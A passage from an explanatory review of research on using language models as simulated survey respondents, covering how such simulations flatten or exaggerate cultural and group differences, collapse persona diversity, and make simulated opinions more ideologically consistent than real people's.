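| Gap erased | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 0% |
| Gap doubled | 30% | 70% | 10 points | 415% |
| Both too high | 50% | 70% | 10 points | 104% |
| Countries swapped | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |

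The percentages make the errors look larger than they are. Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so half the gap gives a quarter of the score and triple the gap gives about ten times the score. The square root of the percentage gives a better sense of scale, so a CDP of 25% means that roughly half of the difference between countries remains.

### The audit

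Chae and colleagues tested four open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B), and each model simulated 300 people per country. They used six questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and a 50-item personality test for Argentina, Australia and India. With four models and two sets of questions, there are eight comparisons for each way of writing the persona.

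| Persona | What the model is told | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | It is an average human being born and living in the country | 184–501% |
| Short profile | A one-line character assigned to the country, expanded into a brief biography | 44–99% |
| Rich profile | More than 20 details, such as income, religion, exercise habits and political leaning | 14–59% |

The rich profiles made the countries most alike in all eight comparisons, but they were also usually the most accurate. They had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight and the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers in six, so a researcher choosing a method by accuracy would usually have picked the one that most reduced the differences between countries. When Qwen3.5-27B answered the World Values Survey, for example, the rich profiles had a divergence from real answers of 0.085, against 0.247 for the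 country-only prompt, but preserved only 27% of the cultural divergence.

The country-only prompt probably scored high because simulated people from the same country gave such similar answers, not because the model pushed countries' average opinions two or five times too far apart. All 300 simulated Germans received an identical prompt, so their answers likely cluster on one or two options. If every simulated German picks option 2 and every simulated Kenyan picks option 1, their answers don't overlap, and the CDP will be far above 100% even if the real averages are also one point apart. Like the share of variance that group membership explains, CDP rises both when the gap between groups widens and when the groups become too uniform.

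*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports this combination. Country-only prompts moved the average answers only part of the way towards the country's real position, while individual answers varied far less than real people's. Such prompts may therefore flatten the averages and still receive a caricature score.

The low scores for the rich profiles have a similar complication. Chae and colleagues drew the details at random from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans were as likely as simulated Germans to be devout or well paid. Real Kenyans and Germans differ in religiosity and income, and this explains some of their differences in opinion. They acknowledge that the sampling may explain part of the flattening. A better test would give each simulated country a realistic mix of people.

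### Why a good accuracy score can hide both distortions

One reason is that an accuracy score averages the size of each country's error, which hides whether the errors narrow or widen the gap between countries. In the table of made-up simulations, erasing the gap, doubling it and shifting both countries upwards all produce an average error of 10 points.

The other reason is that real countries differ less from one another than models differ from real people. On the World Values questions, the average country was only 0.022 from the cross-country average, while the typical simulation was 0.235 from the country it was meant to match. Chae and colleagues altered the real data to show how little error comes from erasing or exaggerating cultural differences by comparison. Giving every country the same average answers produced only 9.3% of a typical simulation's error on the World Values Survey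 and 2.3% on the personality test. Increasing each country's distance from the average by half raised the CDP to 231–254% but added at most 3.9% of the typical error.

Scoring models by how often they guess a person's exact answer has a related problem, because the best guess about someone you know little about is the most common answer among people like them. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, built personas from real World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries and had models answer for them. Always giving the most common answer in the person's country would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, even though it gives everyone in a country the same opinion.

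Extra training on the survey itself raised the accuracy of Ziaei's best model by 8 points, to 57.9%, but reduced the spread of its answers. The model kept half of the real spread, measured by standard deviation. For Nigeria it kept 11%, compared with 70–87% for the Western, rich and democratic countries in the sample. Unlike Chae's detailed profiles, Ziaei's personas reflected each country's actual respondents, so random details can't explain the lost spread.

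### Which countries differ, and by how much

In the last row of the made-up table, the simulation has the two countries swapped. It is wrong about both, yet its CDP is a perfect 100%. Chae and colleagues warn that their measure captures only the size of the differences. They suggest adding a distance that accounts for the order of the answers, or a check on whether the simulation ranks the countries correctly.

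Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured the size and pattern of differences between societies separately. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how acceptable 150 everyday scenarios were, such as laughing or flirting in particular situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. They measured size by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the real averages, and pattern by correlating the estimates with the real averages.

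The models did poorly on both measures. They estimated the differences between societies at 43–49% of their real size. The correlation with the real pattern averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, and correcting for survey noise raised it only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. They did badly on ordinary behaviour like talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model recovered the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

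Eriksson and colleagues used much stronger models than Chae and colleagues did, and they asked for averages directly, which avoids the loss of variety that comes from simulating one respondent at a time. The models still understated the differences between societies, and correcting the spread of their estimates would not have fixed their weak match to the real pattern of differences. A CDP of 100% is therefore reassuring only if something else shows that the right countries differ.

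CDP needs real survey data for the same countries and questions, so it can't be used for a population that nobody has surveyed. Some of the measured differences between countries may come from translation, survey year or how people in a country use rating scales. The audit used only English prompts and fairly small models, and its personality test covered just three countries.

### Persona collapse

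CDP compares whole countries, so a simulation could score well on it even if the simulated people within each country were oddly alike. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the individuals. They call it *persona collapse* when a model receives many different personas but produces a population of people who are similar to one another.

The researchers wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies and appearance, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test in those roles. Each set of 44 answers can be treated as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, where people with similar answers are close together. They compared the simulated people's points with those of 2,058 real Americans in three ways.

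*Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby, with "nearby" defined by the distance to the real person's own closest real neighbours. *Uniformity* measures whether the simulated people spread out or clump, using a statistic that is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and close to 1 for tight clusters. Real people scored 0.57. *Complexity* estimates how many independent ways people differ from those most like them, and was 14.4 for real people.

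No model matched people on all three measures: coverage, complexity and uniformity. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was only 7.3, so its population reached most regions of the space but varied in about half as many ways as real people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had a complexity of 22.3 and an almost ideal uniformity of 0.50. On those two measures it looked like the best simulator, but its coverage was 0.06, which means that its varied people hardly resembled the real ones. Another role-play model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave the middle answer, 3 out of 5, to 83.7% of the questions. On a set of moral dilemmas, the same model used the widest range of answers of all eight models, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a model will do well on another.

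Adding more personas did not close the gap. Extra training on role-play narrowed the population in both model families where Xiao and colleagues could compare before and after. When the personas introduced themselves in their own words, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. The attributes that most personas mentioned are largely the kind that *CoMPosT* found models exaggerate.

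Xiao and colleagues also found a conflict between following a persona and resembling people. Some personas specified a high or low level of a trait such as extraversion. In the models that followed these instructions most reliably, the high and low groups were more than 6 standard deviations apart, and in Qwen3-32B they were 13.7 apart. The researchers compare this with ordinary group differences in personality, where a gap of 2 already counts as huge. That comparison is a little unfair, because their groups are defined by the trait itself. If real people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds on a trait are about 4 standard deviations apart. The models still exaggerate by this standard, but less than the original comparison suggests.

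The human reference is also imperfect, because the personas came from many countries and the real people were all American. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since a worldwide population would be harder to cover, but a realistic set of mostly foreign personas might also miss some Americans. They tested no leading commercial models, and because they also tested no base models, the study can't show how much of the collapse comes from post-training.

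## Fourteen thousand survey respondents and their simulated counterparts

Xiao and colleagues tested invented personas. A researcher can instead base each persona on a real survey respondent, then compare the model's answers with that person's.

Simulated survey samples became popular after Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of one, many* in 2023. They gave a language model the backgrounds of respondents to US surveys, and its answers reproduced patterns of opinion in the real data. Researchers now call such a simulated population a silicon sample. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues objected that such simulated answers varied too little and changed with the prompt's wording and when the researchers ran it.

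Later work supported both sides. Suchecki and Florès cite tests by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated shoppers' rankings of personal-care products matched real shoppers' rankings nearly as well as the real shoppers' own consistency allowed. They also cite C. Wang, who simulated respondents to the European Social Survey in 2026. Adding the country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulation still recovered almost nothing about individuals.

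### One real person behind every persona

To find out how a method can succeed with groups and fail with individuals, Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 respondents from the same survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person with 31 facts from that person's answers: the country, nine circumstances such as age, health and how well the household copes on its income, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much it matters to follow rules or care for nature.

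Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then took on that person's role and answered 15 questions the real person had already answered, on subjects including trust, immigration, inequality, climate change and religion. The models received each question separately, so they could not look back at earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

The researchers next fitted a regression that predicted answers from the 31 facts, once for the people and once for each model. They scored it only on respondents left out of the fitting. The score, R², is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. Because the models' answers varied by different amounts, the researchers also converted the scores into units of human variance:

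persona-explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

For example, if the facts predict 80% of a model's variation and its answers vary half as much as people's, the result is 0.4. The table gives averages over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance (people = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
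| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions (of 15) | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the conditional mean | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The same 31 facts produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. People's answers differ mostly because of things those facts leave out, including personal history, mood that day and error. The models had little besides the facts to make their answers differ.

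Noise could also make people look less predictable than they are, since someone may choose 6 today and 7 next week. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini.

The excess was largest on questions about authority and trust. Gemini's answers on whether most people can be trusted varied more with the persona alone than people's answers varied in total. On interest in politics, the models' answers varied less than people's. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people. One in five people were not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated people. Across the 15 questions, the models' averages were about half a standard deviation from people's, usually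 towards more political engagement and more concern for the climate. This shift resembles the assistant default, but the study could not establish the cause.

### Which facts the models relied on

The models relied most on the facts closest in meaning to the question. Country was the best predictor of how responsible real people felt for reducing climate change. The best predictor of GPT-5-mini's answers was the persona's rating of caring for nature, which accounted for 62% of the predictable variation, compared with 25% in people's answers. Across all the questions, personal values accounted for 37% of the predictable variation in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's.

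The prompt may have encouraged this, because it gave the values last, just before the question, and Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order. When a prompt has just said that following rules matters a great deal to someone, "yes" is the obvious answer to whether children should learn obedience. Florès also runs a company that sells synthetic samples, though the results do little to support that business.

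The number of effective dimensions shows how many separate patterns the 15 answers contain. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between questions, which measure how much variation each independent pattern carries:

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For two questions whose answers correlate at *r*, this measure equals 2 / (1 + *r*²). Two unrelated questions count as two dimensions, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6, and two perfectly correlated questions count as one. The models had about five dimensions where people had nearly ten, so a few answers from a simulated person are a better guide to the rest than a few from a real person. This could happen if the models base many answers on the same few values, but the measure does not identify the cause.

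### Near the average, far from the person

The *conditional mean* is the average answer of real people who share a given profile. Hardly anyone shares all 31 facts, so Suchecki and Florès estimated this mean with the regression fitted to other people's answers. The models' answers correlated with the estimate at 0.59 and 0.55, but with the answers of the real person each persona was based on at only 0.28 and 0.26.

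Real people's answers correlate at only 0.44 with the conditional mean, the average answer among people with the same profile, because individuals vary around it. If fifty such people average 6 on a ten-point scale, some might answer 2 and others 10. A model that answers 6 for all fifty is closer to the average than most of them are, but it gets most of their answers wrong.

The models applied a consistent rule that only partly matched the one that holds among people, so a regression trained on real answers predicted individuals better than either model did. If the models had simply returned the human average, their answers would have correlated perfectly with that average, and at 0.44 with the matched person's answers, the same as the regression.

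The models' answers were clearly closer to the conditional mean than people's own answers only after the researchers removed each model's average error on each question, which an analyst with no real data could not do. Before that correction, Gemini's answers were slightly farther from the conditional mean than people's own, measured by squared distance, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer.

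### Asking again and taking facts away

Asking the same persona repeatedly recovers little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put all 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. Two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between repeats was 0.098 in human units, about 12% of the variance among people that the persona leaves unexplained. The repeats also differ at random, whereas two real people with the same profile may differ in lasting ways.

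In another test, the researchers removed the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answer to each question. In one version they deleted the lines, and in another they kept the labels and wrote "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt itself affected the answers. Both versions cut the persona-explained variance roughly in half, from 0.427 to 0.230 and 0.219. More than half of the answers changed, compared with 29.5% when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

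GPT-5-mini then relied more on the 28 facts that remained, which explained more variance than they had when the full persona was in the prompt (0.230 against 0.184). In an earlier run that removed only the strongest fact, the second strongest became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions. The effect depended on the question. Without household income, health and main activity, the variance explained by the persona fell by about 90% for simulated life satisfaction. It rose for the question of whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, where the persona's liking for new experiences became the strongest influence.

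The most common answer to each question also rose from 45% of answers to 55%. Suchecki and Florès conclude that the model does not represent its own ignorance. Their prompt demanded exactly one option and no explanation, which left GPT-5-mini little room to express doubt. Doubt could still have appeared as a wider spread of answers, but on average the spread narrowed.

### A lookup table as the competitor

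Chen and colleagues found over-determination with shorter personas and different models. Their benchmark tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. When Americans were asked whether men should be the achievers outside the home while women look after it, political views explained about 10% of the variation in their answers, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers.

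That is one of the extreme cases. The median excess over all the US comparisons was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Some of this may be chance, because Chen and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 respondents per question but calculated the human share from the full survey. If 100 people fall at random into seven political categories, the categories will explain about 6% of the variation on average. That cannot account for 60–69%, but it is as large as many of the smaller excesses. Suchecki and Florès avoided this inflation by scoring their regression on people not used to fit it.

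Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the US questions, and the best model matched it. On the World Values questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right 17–28% of the time. A team using the simulation to find the group with the strongest views would often have picked the wrong one. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team would have picked the wrong group in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

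*SimBench* covers a wider range of behaviour, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. It combines 20 datasets and asks how a whole group's answers would be distributed. The score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers)

Predicting an even split across the options scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering did not help. The larger models that Chen and colleagues tested still exaggerated differences between groups, so scale may improve predictions of a group's answers without correcting this exaggeration.

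### Black and Republican, or one of the two

Simulation is most tempting for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) point out in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that a wave of a major US survey panel may include only about thirty Black Republicans. They asked eight models how 1,000 people with one, two or three given traits would answer questions from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, and compared the results with the answers of every real group of at least 20 respondents.

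Their test uses a model's errors to infer which traits it takes into account. A model makes one pattern of errors when it simulates Black respondents and another when it simulates Republicans. If it uses both traits to simulate a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the sum of the two patterns. If it ignores one trait, its errors should resemble the pattern for the other trait alone. A single pattern was the better match in 75–82% of cases.

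The raw figure overstates the problem, because the better of two single-trait patterns sometimes fits better than the combination by chance. In artificial data, a single-trait pattern fit better in 40% of cases even when the model combined both traits perfectly, and in only 84% of cases when the model always dropped one. Rescaled between those two limits, all eight models were at least 83% of the way to always using one trait. With three traits, the full combination was the best match in only 8–10% of cases.

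Among real people, the effects of different traits roughly added up. For example, the gap between Black Republicans' views and the national average was about the sum of the gaps for Black people and for Republicans. The trait that the models kept was the one that mattered more to real opinion only 53–58% of the time, barely better than chance. They dropped race and religion most often, although these had the strongest influence on real answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could examine the base versions of two model families, and these already neglected race and religion about as much.

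The "one to two dimensions" in this study are traits in the persona, while the five effective dimensions of Suchecki and Florès are patterns among the answers. The two studies also differ on how many facts a model uses. Suchecki and Florès found that the three strongest facts accounted for 54–58% of the predictable variation in the models' answers and 60% in people's, so their models drew on several facts at once. Perhaps models combine explicit value ratings more readily than demographic labels, but neither study tested this.

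### When changing the whole identity changes almost nothing

Robbani (2026) reports a contrary result in *Readable, Faithful, Used*: replacing the entire identity in the prompt barely changed the answers. The model was Mistral-7B, a small open base model, and each persona had two traits, such as age group and party. Robbani read off the probability the model gave to each answer letter instead of asking it for an answer. Swapping one group for another brought the prediction about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37.

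On a wider set of questions, the figure was 3.2%, or 3.9% for a post-trained version of the model. The effect varied by trait, from 1.0% for education and income to 9.2% for race and political ideology. This percentage compares the movement with the model's own error, so a model that is badly wrong about everyone will score low even if it separates the groups correctly. In an example from the paper that is easier to interpret, a real gap of 11 points between two age groups shrank to 1.7 points in the model.

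Mistral-7B did hold relevant information. Robbani found an attention head, one of the model's 1,024 small components that pass information between words, in which demographic groups with similar real opinions tended to produce similar activity. This pattern was weaker when the prompt also contained a survey question. Predictions read directly from that head were 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still, so the head was little help in telling groups apart on a particular question.

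The studies differ in what they told the model, what they collected and which models they tested.

| Study | Persona | Output collected | Models | Effect of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suchecki and Florès | 31 facts, including 21 values | One answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini | 2.4 to 3.2 times as strong as in people |
| Chen and colleagues | Five to seven traits | One answer, or written probabilities | Two Claude, two Llama | Strongly exaggerated for political views |
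| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | One to three traits | Spread of 1,000 imagined people | Eight, from 7B models to GPT-5.5 | Party and gender nearly doubled, race and religion about right when used alone |
| Robbani | Two traits | Probabilities of answer letters | Mistral-7B | Very weak |

The form of the output can greatly affect how much a model exaggerates group differences. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 48% for one group and 52% for another. If answers are drawn in those proportions, the group explains less than 0.2% of their variation. If the model always returns its most likely answer, everyone in the first group disagrees, everyone in the second agrees, and the group explains all of the variation. Gemini ran in roughly this second way, with its temperature at 0. Output form doesn't fully explain the exaggeration, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated about as much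 when it wrote out probabilities as when it chose one answer.

Reading letter probabilities may also understate what a post-trained model can do, since *SimBench* found that such models predict groups much better when they write out percentages. The base model's weak response fits the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that base models shrink group differences while post-trained ones enlarge them. But post-training made Mistral-7B only slightly more responsive, so post-training can't be the only factor. Size may matter too, since the smallest model Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated least when giving single answers.

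The choice of traits explains part of the remaining difference. Robbani saw the largest movement when the persona included political ideology, which is also where Chen and colleagues found the greatest exaggeration. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. A small model given two demographic labels can make groups too alike, while a commercial model given political labels or value ratings makes them too different. The form of the output does not explain everything, because when Rennard and Xypolopoulos varied it alone, their models still relied mostly on one trait, whether they described 1,000 people, answered as one person at a time or gave letter probabilities. No study gave Robbani's prompts to the commercial models that exaggerated, so how much each difference contributes to the contrast is unknown.

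### What the proposed remedies achieve

Further training on survey data works best on questions like those in the training set. Robbani notes that the method by Suh and colleagues loses accuracy on other surveys. In Ziaei's experiment, such training made answers more accurate but less varied. Training models to imitate people more generally may help even less. In three versions of another model family that Robbani tested, training on ten billion tokens of human behaviour changed accuracy by 0.03 at most.

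The evidence is stronger for asking a model for a group's distribution of answers before simulating any individual. When Chen and colleagues had models write a probability for each option, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real US answers fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for the models that reliably followed the format, but the smallest model failed to give a usable answer 85% of the time. The exaggeration remained, and the models still predicted individuals' answers no better than the lookup table.

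An ordinary program can turn the distribution into simulated people by drawing answers in the stated proportions, which avoids the models' own poor sampling. But if it draws the answer to each question separately, a simulated person's answers will be related only through the profile, whereas real people's answers are also linked in other ways. Suchecki and Florès propose adding deviations from the average that match those of real people in size, stability and the links between questions. They have not built such a system, and it would need real data to calibrate the deviations. They also describe a method by Leng and colleagues that mixes the outputs of several prompts and models to match a human benchmark. This can correct averages but does not supply the missing differences between individuals.

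Adding psychological detail does not solve the problem either. The 14,000 personas already contained 21 value ratings, which caused most of the over-determination. Removing the strongest facts lowered GPT-5-mini's persona-explained variance to 0.230, close to the human 0.192, but it also made the answers more alike, with total variance falling to 43% of people's. Much longer records of a person's own answers may not help. In Florès's analysis of digital twins, using up to 500 of those answers gave an accuracy of 0.757, against 0.765 for demographics alone.

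For small groups, a simple calculation on real data does better than any of the models tested. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the answers of groups defined by two traits by adding the real results for each trait and subtracting the national average. For Black Republicans, this needs survey results for all Black respondents and for all Republicans, which are much easier to collect. On average, the estimate put 6.2% of respondents in the wrong answer category, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o-mini's simulation of the same groups.

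## Simulated people are more ideologically consistent than real ones

In Suchecki and Florès's study, the simulated Europeans' answers contained about half as many separate patterns as real people's. Political scientists would say the simulated answers show too much *constraint*, the degree to which a population's attitudes on some issues predict its attitudes on others. The term comes from Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*.

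Converse compared ordinary Americans with candidates for Congress in 1958. The candidates' answers to different domestic questions correlated at 0.53 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The public's answers correlated at only 0.23 on domestic questions, and at 0.11 between domestic and foreign ones. Knowing that a voter wanted federal aid for schools therefore did little to predict the voter's view of military aid abroad. Converse argued that few people learn which opinions go together unless they follow politics closely.

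In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave demographic personas to 28 models and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. Across the models, the simulated Americans showed substantially more constraint than the real ones.

### Measuring how well opinions hang together

Most survey questions offer only a few answers, which hides part of the relationship between two attitudes. Barrie and Cerina therefore used *polychoric correlation*, which assumes that each answer reflects a hidden attitude on a continuous scale, that these attitudes follow a bell curve, and that a person's answer changes when the attitude crosses a threshold. The method then finds the correlation between the hidden attitudes that best fits the number of people who gave each combination of answers. For example, if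 two yes-or-no questions each split the public in half and 70.5% of people give the same answer to both, the ordinary correlation is 0.41 but the polychoric correlation is 0.6.

Fifty-two questions have 1,326 such correlations, so the researchers summarized them with two numbers. One is the share of all variation that the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation, and in political surveys it often resembles a left–right scale. If *k* questions all correlate at *r*, the calculation is:

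share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair of questions in a three-question survey has a correlation of 0.2, the first principal component explains 47% of the variance in the standardized answers. If the correlation is 0.6, it explains 73%. It would explain 33% even if the questions were unrelated, so these shares are comparable only between surveys with the same number of questions.

The other number, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation table, |*R*|. The determinant is 1 when the questions are unrelated, and falls to 0 when the answers to some questions completely determine the answer to another. One common form is:

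effective dependence = 1 − |*R*|^(1/*k*)

Effective dependence captures correlations between questions that the first principal component misses. Suppose four questions form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and none between the pairs. The first component explains 47.5% of the variation, the same as if all four questions correlated with one another at 0.3. Effective dependence is 0.56 for the two pairs and 0.10 for the four evenly correlated questions.

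### What this does to one person

A woman might be religious, support redistribution and oppose immigration. In the made-up populations below, the public splits evenly on each of these three questions, and the three attitudes are equally correlated with one another. Being religious, opposing redistribution and opposing immigration count as conservative answers.

| Correlation | First component's share | Effective dependence | People who are conservative on all three or on none | Chance that a religious opponent of immigration supports redistribution |
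|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 0.04 | 35% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 0.29 | 56% | 21% |

At a correlation of 0.2, nearly two in five people who share her religion and her view of immigration also share her view of redistribution. At 0.6, only about one in five do, and the population has about a third fewer people with her combination of views. A model that always gave the most likely answer would get her view of redistribution wrong in both populations, so its sample would include nobody like her.

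Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, gave Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B the profiles of 2,000 people from 20 European countries and asked for 19 numbers about each person, mostly on trust, politics and well-being. Within countries, the average size of the correlations between these numbers was 0.193 for the real people and about 0.36 for both models. When a model simulated ten people in one reply, the figure rose to 0.459 for Qwen and 0.596 for Llama. The order of the correlations from weakest to strongest was still much the same as in the human data, so the models mainly exaggerated patterns that exist.

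This excess consistency also appears outside politics. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models pose as Lithuanian employees and answer a 68-question survey about change at work, engagement and performance. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the typical correlation between questions was 0.36 for the models and 0.22 for the 263 real employees. Simulated data like this can lead to false conclusions about causes. The researchers checked seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another, that were not significant in the human data. Four were significant in the models' data.

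### Taking out the persona's traits

Barrie and Cerina also measured how much constraint remained after they accounted for the persona's traits, such as age or education. Constraint fell far more in the models than in people.

In a made-up example, suppose the traits explain 5% of the variation in each of two human attitudes that correlate at 0.2, and 50% of the variation in two simulated attitudes that correlate at 0.6. If the traits push both attitudes in the same direction, the correlation that remains is:

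remaining correlation = (*r* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share that the traits explain. The human correlation falls only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.16, while the simulated one falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In this example, nearly all the excess correlation comes from the same few traits shaping every answer. This is another effect of over-determination, because a persona that determines each answer also makes the answers correlate with one another.

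*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) found a likely reason for this consistency. It compared 18 models with a large US election survey, and the models relied heavily on the respondent's party on every issue. If a model bases two answers on party, they will agree with each other even if it has learned no direct link between the issues.

### A missing second dimension

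The third result is that models miss much of how people differ once their position on the main dimension is known. Barrie and Cerina computed the principal components of the human answers and measured how much of each model's variation fell along them. The models put too much weight on the first component and too little on the rest. Using the human components for both people and models matters because a model's own second component might describe something quite different from people's.

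On a single left–right scale, the religious woman's two conservative views and one left-wing view put her near the middle, alongside people with mild opinions on everything. On a second scale that contrasted economic with cultural views, she would be near one end. A simulation without that second scale will tend to portray her as a moderate.

Human opinion has many such secondary dimensions. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues) found that people's views on 64 topics fell into nine separate clusters. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models predict which of 17 music genres each of 9,249 Americans liked. The simulated people liked too many genres, and the models badly distorted which tastes go together, so the links between tastes were wrong as well as too strong.

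### How much human inconsistency is survey error

People misread questions, tick the wrong box and make up opinions on the spot. Converse interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and concluded from their shifting answers that many had no real opinion on some issues. The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the instability. On either view, random variation weakens the correlations in the human data, so a model that answered more steadily would look too consistent even if it matched people's underlying attitudes.

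If a share *e* of the variation in every answer is random error, the observed correlation is (1 − *e*) times the true one. Error would have to make up two-thirds of the variation to turn a true correlation of 0.6 into 0.2. To explain the whole gap between people and models in Robinson's one-at-a-time test, it would have to make up about 46%. That is a lot, particularly as the 19 numbers include age and income, but it is possible for single opinion questions. Survey error could therefore explain much of the gap between people and models where that gap is moderate.

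Barrie and Cerina's procedure doesn't correct answers that respondents gave carelessly. They redrew the sample of survey respondents many times, which shows how much the results depend on who happened to be interviewed. They also filled in missing answers several times and used polychoric correlation, which adjusts for coarse answer options.

Random error in people's answers is a poor explanation for the secondary structure that models lack. It weakens people's secondary patterns as well as the main one, so without it those patterns would be clearer and the models would fall further short. Part of the missing structure may, however, reflect systematic habits of answering that have no political meaning. Some people, for example, agree with almost any statement, which links their answers to unrelated questions.

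The correlation between people's answers can itself change with question order. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rated their life in general and one area of it. The two ratings correlated at about 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. The paper proposes comparing models with a range of human results, and counting a simulation as a failure if its answers have a cleaner structure than people's. That makes sense for anyone replacing a survey. Someone who wants to know what people really think has less reason to reproduce their slips, though on reflection people would still have to work through genuine conflicts between their views.

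### Questionnaires on which the structure survives

Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Beyond words*. They found that GPT-4o consistently applied implicit theories of how different people would answer questions about needs and values, even on a newly written questionnaire.

*Beyond Words*, a summary by Symanto, a company that sells psychological AI tools, describes 7,290 personas that researchers created from social traits and personality profiles. The personas' answers to 24 questions about autonomy, competence and relatedness to others fell into the same six groups as answers from human samples in four countries. When the researchers added two needs of their own, excitement and transcendence, the answers to the 40 questions fell cleanly into ten groups.

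The results for values were weaker. A standard theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz predicts which values tend to go together and which conflict. GPT-4o reproduced seven of the nine compatibilities but only seven of the twelve conflicts. The conflicts it missed involved social change and minority worldviews. The personas' cultural background made almost no difference to their answers.

This contradicts Barrie and Cerina less than it seems to. Questions about the same need resemble each other in meaning, so a model can group them without knowing much about people. But whether religious people support redistribution depends on a country's parties and history, and can't be worked out from the meaning of the questions. A very tidy result may also be tidier than real people's answers would be. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 took on the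 personalities of real individuals, and its answers were more consistent and more distinctly structured than those individuals' own.

Models can also do poorly on familiar types of question. The Lithuanian survey used established questionnaires, but the models separated its topics less well than the employees did.

### Where the extra consistency may come from

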